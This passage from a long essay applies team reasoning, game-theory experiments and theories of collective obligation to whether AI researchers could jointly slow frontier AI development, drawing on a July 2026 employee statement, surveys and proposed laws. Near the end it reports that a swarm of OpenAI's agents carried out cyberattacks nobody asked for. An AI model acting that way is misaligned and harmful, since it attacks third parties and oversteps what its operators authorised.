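The fit is good in Games 2, 4 and 5. It is worst in Game 3, where C and D do equally well against a random choice and the table divides the level-1 players evenly between them. Colman and colleagues suggested that C did well against E in Games 1 and 4 because the pair had more to gain, £4 in total instead of £2. But the gain was the same in both games, while 53% chose C in Game 1 and 86% in Game 4. The mixture accounts for this difference, because C is the best reply to a random choice in Game 4 but not in Game 1. So perhaps only half of the participants were team reasoning even in Game 4, where nearly all of them chose the team's option.

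Cognitive hierarchy alone can't explain why half the participants chose C in Games 1, 2 and 5, since no player above level 0 would do so. Goodwill towards a partner who chooses at random can't explain it either, because in Game 1 the pair's total would then be higher on average with D (£14) than with C (£13.33). Social projection is a better explanation. If people assume that their partner will do whatever they do, C is worth £8 to them, D £7 and E £6, and they will also report that they expect their partner to choose C. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) accept this as a possible explanation of their results in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, a reply to their critics. They add that it fails in simple games where the best plan gives the two players different things to do, such as when one researcher should leave and the other stay.

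Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one of the Amsterdam games, two players each picked one of four options, which they could tell apart only by the payoffs. If they matched, they got 10 each for three of the options and 9 each for the fourth, and if they didn't, they got nothing. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, which makes a ten worth 2.5 on average and the nine 2.25, so level-1 players pick a ten, and so do players at higher levels. Team reasoners notice that if both aim for a ten, they have only a one-in-three chance of matching, worth 3.33 each on average, whereas they are sure of 9 each if both choose the nine.

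The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy. The experimenters suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced the participants. The Amsterdam tasks included picking the odd one out, which may have drawn attention to the nine, and the Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to pick their favourites. If a word puzzle can change how people reason in a later game, there may be no fixed share of team reasoners in a population to measure. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) later used new games in which players could lose money as well as win it. The results favoured team reasoning and were inconsistent with players making best replies to a random choice.

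Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) ran a similar test with three slices of a pie, in 11 games. Both players received money only if they chose the same slice. Slices 1 and 2 were always mirror images of each other or identical, so slice 3 was the only one that stood out. These are five of the games, from the results that Karpus and Gold report:

| Both choose slice 1 | Both choose slice 2 | Both choose slice 3 | Share who chose slice 3 |
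|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 30% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |

Team reasoners who allow for the risk of failing to match should choose slice 3 in every game. It was the most popular slice in seven of the 11 games, but cognitive hierarchy can explain three of those seven and also the four exceptions. When slice 3 paid 9 each and the others paid 10, most people chose a slice that paid 10. Players paired at random would earn less than 4 each on average, when they could have had 9 by all choosing slice 3. That choice would have followed Regan's advice to settle for a slightly worse plan that stands out, but only 18% chose slice 3. A profession with several equally good plans for slowing down could fail in the same way.

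The experimenters offered two explanations. People may not come to think as a team when the option that stands out is visibly worse, or they may team reason naively, looking for the best result without considering how likely they are to reach it together. Karpus and the economist Mantas Radzvilas suggested a third, that a team first discards any outcome that is worse for everyone and only then looks for one that stands out. All three explanations were proposed after the results were known. A test of team reasoning also tests assumptions about when people think as a team and what the team wants, so when a prediction fails, a supporter of the theory can often blame one of those assumptions.

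The team's goal was especially hard to identify in an experiment by Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), which used 12 more complicated games. In one of them, the outcome with the highest average payoff gave one player 2 and the other 5, but a team that wanted the greatest mutual benefit would have chosen an outcome that gave them 3 each. The participants' choices varied widely, and many of the results could have come from people who chose at random or made the best reply to a random choice. Karpus and Gold judge the evidence as a whole to be "at best, mixed".

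### From pairs of students to a profession

None of these experiments tested what makes people start to think as "we". Bacharach relied on earlier work in social psychology, including experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even though the experimenter had divided them into groups on trivial grounds. But favouring a group's members is different from reasoning as part of the group. Gold and Colman cite an unpublished study by Gold and Thom, which found that identifying with a group is related to coordinating successfully in games of common interest. Karpus and Gold propose a more direct test, in which experimenters would prompt people to think as a group or as individuals before having them play a simple coordination game.

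The games also differ from the researcher's situation in ways that could make cooperation more or less likely. A student who chose C gave up about a pound, while a researcher might give up her career, which should make cooperation rarer. But researchers can talk to each other and watch what others do, which the students couldn't. The students also knew the payoffs, whereas researchers disagree about them. Even if we accepted Sugden's estimate of 50%, it would be exactly at the threshold in the researchers' two-person game, where Bacharach's team does equally well by holding back or carrying on. It would also be far too low for a plan that needs 70% of a thousand people.

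The effect of the stories may carry over to AI researchers better than the percentages do. If calling a game poker instead of fund-raising can more than halve cooperation, it may matter whether researchers usually describe their field as a race or as a shared problem. This is a guess from a single experiment, and the students' careers did not depend on how the game was described.

### Seeing a problem as "ours"

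A frame is the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation. She can reason as part of a team only if her frame includes the concept "we". Gold divides framing into three steps: noticing a feature of the situation, seeing it as relevant to the choice, and acting on it. In the 1980s, for example, a shopper might have noticed that some oranges came from South Africa, thought this a reason not to buy them, and left them on the shelf. She could have noticed the label without thinking it mattered, or thought it mattered and bought the oranges anyway. Likewise, a researcher can know that she belongs to a profession without taking its interests into account at work, or take them into account and still not act on them.

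Bacharach believed that psychological processes, not decisions, carry a person through these steps. Karpus and Gold compare his view with the drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces, but never both at once. People may start to think as "we" because they belong to the same category, share interests or a common fate, or meet face to face. The payoffs can have the same effect if people see that reasoning separately might leave them all worse off than necessary. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may instead notice that her partner could double-cross her, which discourages her from thinking as "we". Smerilli has modelled players who waver between the "I" and "we" frames for this reason. In an early paper, Bacharach also allowed for someone who sees both frames at once. She cooperates if that is best for the team and at least as good for her as anything she could rationally expect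 from reasoning as an individual.

If Bacharach is right, a researcher can't decide to think as "we" by weighing the advantages, because she is already thinking as "I" or as "we" when she weighs them. At most she can seek out situations likely to prompt "we" thinking, for instance by spending time with people from rival labs.

Sugden's account gives a person more control. As Gold explains it, she chooses whether to see herself as a member of the team, for which she needs some confidence that the others do too, and whether to endorse team reasoning. But she can't defend either choice as the best means to her goals, because she is choosing whose goals count. So she may reason as part of the team, but she makes no mistake if she doesn't.

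### Can a person's goals tell her to think as "we"?

Hurley disagreed with both of them. She held that people should choose the unit of agency that best achieves their goals. An individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, and Hurley took this as a reason to act as part of the group. She thought people need not reason this way each time, because a crude rule of thumb can also produce rational choices.

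This is persuasive in Hi-Lo, where no player can gain by leaving the team. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, a researcher who judges by her own payoffs prefers both holding back, which gives her 8, to both carrying on, which gives her 6. But she gets 10 if she carries on while the other researcher holds back. So she does best by her own goals if he reasons as "we" and she doesn't.

Gold and Colman object more generally that once we accept that groups can be agents, it is unclear why the individual's goals should determine whether she reasons as an individual or as part of a group. They cite the economist Nicholas Bardsley, who observed that someone deciding whether to think as "I" or as "we" is already treating that decision as hers alone. An individualist might answer that individuals come first because they make the decisions. But strictly speaking, the decision-maker is a person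 at one moment, and her preferences may change by the next morning. If making the decision gave an agent priority, a person's goals at that moment would override her plans for her life, which few people accept.

The objection counts equally against individual reasoning, because if no neutral standpoint exists, nobody can prove from one that a person should think as "we" or as "I". Binmore's "I am just me" is therefore a choice of unit rather than a default that others must argue against.

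Morality might provide a neutral standpoint. Regan's cooperators already aim to make the outcome best for everyone, so they need only ask which way of reasoning serves that aim. Gold and Colman reply that this turns a theory of rational choice into a theory of moral choice, and that nobody has shown that a rational person must adopt moral goals.

That reply matters less for a researcher who already has such goals. If she cares only about the average payoff, her goal is the same as the pair's, and she doesn't need a neutral standpoint to compare two ways of pursuing it. Thinking as "we" is better if it makes both researchers more likely to hold back together, and worse if it leads her to hold back alone. A researcher whose main aim is human survival can ask Hurley's question in the same way, and the answer depends on facts about her colleagues. But Hurley's argument doesn't apply to a researcher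 who wants to be among the leaders of her field.

The philosopher David Gauthier has also tried to give her a reason to hold back. As Gold describes his 2013 proposal, a rational theory of interaction gives everyone a single set of directions, and each person's directions are based on the assumption that the others will follow theirs. The outcome must be efficient and share the gains from cooperation fairly, so both researchers would hold back. Gauthier defends this principle by saying that it could belong to a society that everyone had reason to accept as a cooperative venture. But he concedes that he has not connected this social morality to rational choice. A researcher who can get 10 by carrying on still has no reason, in terms of her own goals, to accept 8.

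The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that people have several identities, which can make conflicting demands. She argues that morality requires us to harmonise them by identifying with a community that includes them all. This community is Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an imagined community whose members live by laws that all could accept. Anderson admits that she has no argument that reason requires this, but she hopes that someone will discover principles for deciding which groups to identify with.

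### A researcher with four memberships

The worried researcher belongs to a lab, a country, a profession and humanity, and can think of each as "we". Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are labs, and everyone in each lab reasons perfectly as a team with her colleagues. Carrying on is the dominant option for each lab, so both carry on and get 6. Team reasoning within each lab has only moved the dilemma from individuals to labs. Similarly, if American and Chinese researchers each reason as part of their own country, the dilemma is between the countries.

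If researchers prefer that everyone hold back, they can solve the labs' problem by reasoning as a profession. If most of them would rather race, the profession's best plan is for everyone to carry on. Only someone who reasons as part of humanity would then count the danger to people outside the profession. So whether a larger "we" is safer depends on whose interests it leaves out.

Bacharach's theory predicts that an AI researcher will identify with whichever group her surroundings bring to mind. That will often be her lab, where she sees her colleagues every day and shares their fortunes. At an international conference it might be her profession, and after news of a foreign rival's success it might be her country. She can work out the best plan for each group, but that doesn't settle which group she should identify with. Her strong loyalty to the lab is poor evidence that the lab's plan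 is the right one, since daily contact would produce that loyalty even if the plan were wrong.

Sugden would have her ask which groups she has assurance with. She probably has it with her own team, but she may have little with the profession and almost none with humanity as a whole. She can endorse team reasoning for the profession now and wait for others to do the same, while continuing to do her part at the lab. This is consistent, but it favours whichever group is already organised, and the labs organised themselves to build AI. If she later gained assurance with the profession as well, and its plan conflicted with the lab's, she could not use Sugden's theory to decide which to follow.

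On Hurley's view, an AI researcher should decide what she wants to achieve before she decides which group to act with. If she most wants to prevent a catastrophe, she should act with whichever group is most likely to prevent one. That group might be a few hundred people who are ready to act, rather than her lab or the whole profession. If she most wants her country to stay ahead, the same advice may lead her to race. Gauthier would have her look for directions that she and everyone else involved could accept as fair, which rules out a plan that suits only her own lab. It is less clear how his theory treats members of the public, who bear the risk but make no choices in the game.

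Only Anderson ranks the memberships. On this view, the researcher can remain loyal to her lab and her country, but she should do her part in their plans only where those plans fit a plan that makes room for everybody. If a colleague replies that he reasons as a member of the lab and sees no reason to stop, she can call him partial or short-sighted, but she can't use any of these theories to prove him irrational. She will have to appeal to something he already cares about, such as his own survival or his children's, and show that the lab cannot protect it alone.

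## Whether AI researchers are a group that can act together

An AI researcher who wants to reason as part of a group has to know who belongs to it. The group could be everyone who publishes on machine learning, the technical staff of the leading AI companies, or only her colleagues at her own company. She could also think of the companies as the members, since they decide what to build.

| Candidate group | Rough size |
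|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes on machine learning | 165,000 people |
| Technical staff of the leading companies | Fewer than 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Staff of one of those three companies | 5,600 to 10,500 people |
| The leading companies | Five to seven companies |

The estimate for people who publish comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which counted 165,226 authors of AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, including some who only apply AI tools to other subjects. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn in July 2026 and include recruiters and salespeople, so the number of technical staff must be lower. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts five companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic,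 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge, adds Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Any of these groups could reason as a team if its members could act together and saw themselves as one agent, and if both facts were common knowledge among them.

### What unorganised people can owe together

Researchers at rival companies have no shared organisation that could decide for them. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position can have a duty as a group. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that they sometimes can. In her example, strangers on a train see one passenger attack another and could easily stop him together. If they don't, she argued, they are responsible as a group, because any reasonable person could see what to do. When the right action is less obvious, she thought they could still be responsible for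 failing to organise themselves to decide what to do.

Stephanie Collins argued in 2013 that only a group with some way of making decisions can have duties. In her view, each person in an unorganised crowd has her own duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Held's and Collins's views lead to similar advice for AI researchers. Because researchers disagree about the best plan, Held could blame them as a group for failing to organise, but hardly for failing to carry out one particular plan. Collins would have each of them work towards organising.

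Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, explains why such people need to think about the group. Two hikers find a third trapped under a tree that they can lift only together. If each considers just her own best response, she concludes that she must help only if the other does. If neither starts, both can walk on without breaking any duty. Schwenkenbecher argues that the hikers have a collective obligation because only the two of them together can lift the tree, and each has sufficient reason to rank doing so highest. She adds that most people would try to persuade a reluctant hiker rather than take her reluctance as given. Similarly, an AI researcher who says that her colleagues would never hold back may not have asked them.

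In another of Schwenkenbecher's cases, a man is trapped between a train and the platform, and dozens of commuters push the train away from him. They could succeed without everyone's help, whereas the hikers could not. If the danger remains as long as a single leading AI company carries on, the companies are like the hikers, because all of them have to stop. The researchers within one company are more like the commuters, because some of them could stop it without the rest. If the company needed two thirds of its researchers to continue, any group of more than a third could stop it.

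Dietz proposes that we can say a group ought to do something only if its members could at least make and keep an explicit agreement. How much this rules out depends on what "could" means. If all 165,000 people who publish on machine learning wanted to stop, they could sign an agreement online tomorrow. If we also take into account their actual reluctance, they have almost no chance of agreeing. Keeping an agreement would be harder still, because the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey alone worked in 92 countries, and nobody could monitor them all.

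The staff of one company can meet, and they would soon notice who had stopped work. Technical staff at several companies could make an agreement but would find it hard to monitor one another. A researcher at a leading lab told Field and colleagues that it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following rules against AI that improves itself. The companies themselves are few enough to negotiate and can give their employees orders, but they would need similar checks on each other.

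### Pacing the Frontier

The best evidence that people at rival companies can act together is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave two main reasons. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement.

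The open letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,224 a day later (the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That is a rise of 17% in five days. If thousands of people had only been waiting for their colleagues to sign first, we might expect a larger rise once the names were public, although the organisers may already have reached most of the people likely to sign.

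A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day. It contained 867 names and 267 anonymous signers, or 24% of the total. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves only 18 from all other employers. That evening, Andrew Trask compared the latest numbers with LinkedIn's staff counts, in figures that thezvi quotes:

| Company | Share who had signed | Staff | Signers |
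|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because it includes signers from other parts of Google. The share of researchers who signed may be higher than the percentages suggest, because the staff counts include people in every kind of job. But some signers weren't researchers either, including a recruiter and an account executive. If half of Anthropic's staff did technical work and all its signers were in that half, about 20% of its technical staff would have signed. The signers were also unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

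### What a signature tells a colleague

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Like the letter from Google and OpenAI employees on military uses of AI, the list makes the named signers' views common knowledge. Here, they support preparing for a slowdown. A researcher at OpenAI can now see whether anyone at Anthropic or Google signed.

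But none of the signers promised to hold back. They say "we" only when they make their request, and they leave the pacing to companies and governments. They may see themselves as a group of petitioners but not as a group that could choose to slow the work.

The signers also don't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

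Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording hid such differences. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while signers might mean the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, but thought this was right because it allowed more people to sign. But the ambiguity is a disadvantage for team reasoning, because signers learn less about each other's aims.

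Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement after it appeared, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So employees of those companies could sign without opposing their employer. But in 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against their own company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project of the US Department of Defense, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts. That petition is better evidence that the staff of one company can think of themselves as "we" in a dispute with its management.

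Even with such senior support, almost a quarter of the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. An anonymous signature helps colleagues estimate how many people share their concern, but it gives them nobody to approach. It would be little help to Regan's cooperators, who have to identify one another. It would be more useful to Bacharach's team members, who need only the probability that someone will do her part in a plan. But the share of people who sign a petition could be far above or below that probability.

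Signing also doesn't reliably predict what a person will do. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger shared many of the same fears and both signed in July, but only Coxon later resigned. Not signing is even harder to interpret. Of the 90% of Anthropic's staff who had not signed by the first evening, some may have disagreed and others may not have heard about it in time.

### How researchers differ on risk and speed

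Surveys reach many researchers who would never see a petition that circulates in a few companies. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked what worried them most, only 3% mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%) and misuse (10%).

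These results can be consistent with the 2023 survey described earlier, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). A person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about the misuse she already sees. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain they are and how differently they think about risk. Their own question has a similar fault, because it doesn't show what worries a person second most. Only about 4% of the people they invited responded, and researchers with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

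Four in ten respondents to the 2024 survey said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). Those who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions, so we can't measure a change by comparing them. The majority in the newer survey also combines people who want to slow development with people who want to stop it.

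To find the reasons behind such differences, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them, but almost all wanted more transparency. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample was not random.

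The interviews suggest that company researchers and academics do not yet share a picture of the problem. People at the leading companies said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself and that their managers encouraged this. But one PhD student said that a university researcher who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and another doubted that most AI researchers even thought about it. So a worried researcher at a leading lab can expect her colleagues to know the argument for holding back, whether or not they accept it. She cannot expect this of a professor she meets at a conference, who may not expect it of her either. People who publish on machine learning, taken as a whole, are therefore far from having the common knowledge that team reasoning needs.

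### Employers, rivals and borders

Employment terms can stop people from finding out what their colleagues think. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, six of them anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, as The Hill reported. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the letter they signed, also points out that whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with their vested financial benefits.

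Two years later, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Speaking out has evidently become easier, at least when employers agree with the message. But a joint plan would require more than stating an opinion. Researchers at rival companies would want to know how far each other's projects had got and whether they had really stopped, and companies treat that information as secret.

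The companies face a different legal difficulty. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, said that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues. Laws against collusion restrict what competitors may agree to, so companies that could make and keep an agreement might not be allowed to. This is one reason to involve a government. Another, experts told Nolan, is that a neutral body could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

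The companies also show few signs of a shared identity. thezvi noted that xAI, now owned by SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the signatures. If stopping works only when all the leading companies do it, one refusal can defeat the others' effort, as when a hiker tries to lift the tree alone. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Still, the heads of several companies called for one after Coxon resigned, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes a struggle to turn such warnings into action.

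Other developers might not accept any limits that the leading companies agreed on. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined them later. OpenAI therefore supported both letters. The two positions are compatible if the pacing applies only to the most advanced automated research. But once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and employees who refuse to work cannot stop outsiders from developing the model further.

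Chinese researchers would have little reason to read the "we" of *Pacing the Frontier* as including them. Almost all of its first signers worked for four American companies, and they addressed the US government. China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Many Chinese researchers may also see no danger that requires a joint plan. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself, and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications that make money, though this is only one person's impression. The pledge proposal leaves open whether Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to take part, and whether Western researchers would take part without them.

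### When AI does the research

The researchers' power to slow development by holding back depends on how much the companies need them. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported. According to Willison, OpenAI used its Sol model to cut the cost of running its systems by 20%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 designed a chip. One professor told Field and colleagues that he expected researchers to "become irrelevant" as AI improved itself and companies needed fewer of them.

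If people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, research stops when they stop, however much of the code an AI writes. Anthropic's staff could then stop more than 20% of the work. Fifteen of the 25 people interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. So for a time, the researchers who do the remaining human work could be more important than before.

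However, the fewer researchers a company needs, the more of them have to hold back to stop it. Suppose it has 2,000 researchers who could do the human part of the work, and it needs 1,000 to carry on. It has to stop if 1,001 of them hold back. If AI reduces the number it needs to 100, then 1,901 have to hold back. The share who must be on the team rises from just over 50% to just over 95%, and in a group this large, a plan almost certainly fails if ω is clearly below the share it needs. Needing fewer researchers doesn't help the company if nearly all of them would hold back, but once it needs none, it can carry on even if all 2,000 refuse.

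People outside the companies may not see this happening. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. Academics and researchers at rival companies would then have to guess how much of the work still depended on people. When holding back alone would do harm, it is usually sensible to wait for better evidence that colleagues would hold back too. But if researchers wait too long, the companies may no longer need them by the time it is clear that enough are willing.

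## What the best joint plan would be, and for whom

Even if enough researchers are willing to act together, they still need an objective and the joint plan that best achieves it. In the games so far, the objective was usually the players' average payoff, and the best plan was easy to find. But a slowdown of AI research would hurt some researchers much more than others, and most of the people it affects are not researchers.

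### What a team should want

Bacharach thought of a team as having its own payoff function, as a person does. At the least, the team should prefer any plan that is better for one member and no worse for the others. This leaves open what to do when one member gains and another loses. Many papers on team reasoning use the average payoff, and Regan, as a utilitarian, also counts everyone's good equally. By this standard, the best plan may require one member to sacrifice for the others and get nothing back.

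Sugden's standard of mutual advantage excludes such plans. Every member must get more than she could guarantee herself and, as Gold explains, these higher payoffs must depend on every member's taking part. Karpus and Gold use a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma to show how the two standards differ. With two researchers as the players, it looks like this:

| | Researcher 2 holds back | Researcher 2 carries on |
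|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 1 holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Researcher 1 carries on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The average is 2.5 if only Researcher 1 carries on, and 2 if both hold back. A team that maximises the average would therefore have Researcher 2 hold back alone and get nothing. But each can guarantee herself 1 by carrying on, so this plan fails Sugden's test. Both get more than 1 only if they both hold back.

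Karpus and Radzvilas propose a way to measure a plan's mutual advantage. They rescale each player's payoffs so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 100, then take the smallest gain any player makes over what she could guarantee herself. If both researchers hold back, Researcher 1 gains 20 points and Researcher 2 gains 33, so the plan's mutual advantage is 20. If both carry on, it is 0. Every other plan leaves at least one researcher with less than she could have guaranteed herself.

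Averaging also assumes that we can compare one person's payoffs with another's. If we multiply all of Researcher 2's payoffs by ten, they still describe the same preferences, but the average becomes highest when Researcher 1 holds back alone. Rescaling avoids this problem.

Bacharach's approach doesn't have to lead to sacrifice. He suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that people who know only each other's payoffs will build fairness into the team's objective, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash's rule ranks outcomes by the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the two researchers would otherwise both carry on, this rule also ranks both holding back above the other three outcomes.

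Choosing a plan by mutual advantage can waste gains that people could have shared. If the payoffs were money, Researcher 1 could carry on alone and pay Researcher 2 2.25 for holding back. Researcher 1 would end up with 2.75 and Researcher 2 with 2.25, so both would do better than with 2 each. A profession could likewise compensate members whose projects have to stop. Sugden's requirement that everyone's participation be necessary is also hard to meet in a large field. If a project stops when 700 of 1,000 researchers hold back, a plan for all 1,000 to hold back doesn't depend on any particular one of them.

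### The people outside the team

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together employ about one in 300,000 people alive. The payoff tables list what researchers gain and lose, but almost everyone exposed to the risk is outside the team.

The members of a cartel reason as a team. They work out which joint plan is best for all of them, such as producing less to raise prices, and each does its part at their customers' expense. An agreement to slow down AI would also restrict what companies produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a slowdown would benefit all the companies, but a cartel can also benefit all its members.

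Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) is blunter: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

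Sugden's standard of mutual advantage would not protect the public even if they counted as members of the team. Under that standard, a plan must give each member more than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. A bystander who would die if the researchers did their worst can guarantee herself almost nothing, so nearly any plan meets the standard for her. Mutual advantage protects people who have something to withhold, such as research, which the public doesn't have.

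A team of researchers could aim at its own members' good or at the good of everyone affected. It could also rule out any plan that exposes outsiders to more than a set level of risk. These three objectives can each favour a different plan, as in this example with invented numbers. The expected gains already account for the chance of catastrophe.

| Plan | Researchers' expected gain | Everyone else's expected gain | Chance of killing everyone |
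|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| Slow down | 8 | 40 | 1% |
| Halt | 1 | 10 | 0.05% |

Carrying on is best for the researchers, but slowing down has the highest total, 48. If the team may not impose more than a 0.1% chance of death on outsiders, it has to halt.

A plan that aimed only at the researchers' own good would be hard to justify to anyone else. Researchers would die in a catastrophe too, so they have a reason to avoid one, but they also get salaries and interesting work in return for the risk. Aiming at the good of everyone affected is fairer, but it can justify endangering people who never agreed to the risk if others gain enough. A limit on the risk imposed on each person prevents this, but someone has to decide where to set it, and a limit of zero would forbid almost everything people do.

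In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic proposal for a law with a limit of this general kind. The government would block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures set only the severity of the harm, and a limit on risk also has to specify how likely that harm may be.

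### The proposed plans

The plan closest to current practice is to keep developing AI, with safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require the leading developers to test their models, publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that if careful companies don't build it, authoritarian states will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

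A more cautious plan is to build the means to slow down later, as AI employees asked in their July 2026 statement. The think tank IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year, partly so that the government can understand and respond to AI that automates AI research. IFP would speed up defensive and commercial uses of AI at the same time. Measures like these keep options open while people disagree about the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety advocates had long concentrated on policies that would make it possible to react quickly later. He thought these policies were not enough, but had seemed to be all that was possible.

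By November, Amodei wanted a law to slow frontier AI development. Lifland (2026) quotes its main terms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

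Amodei had given his reasons in September. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that it can be built safely.

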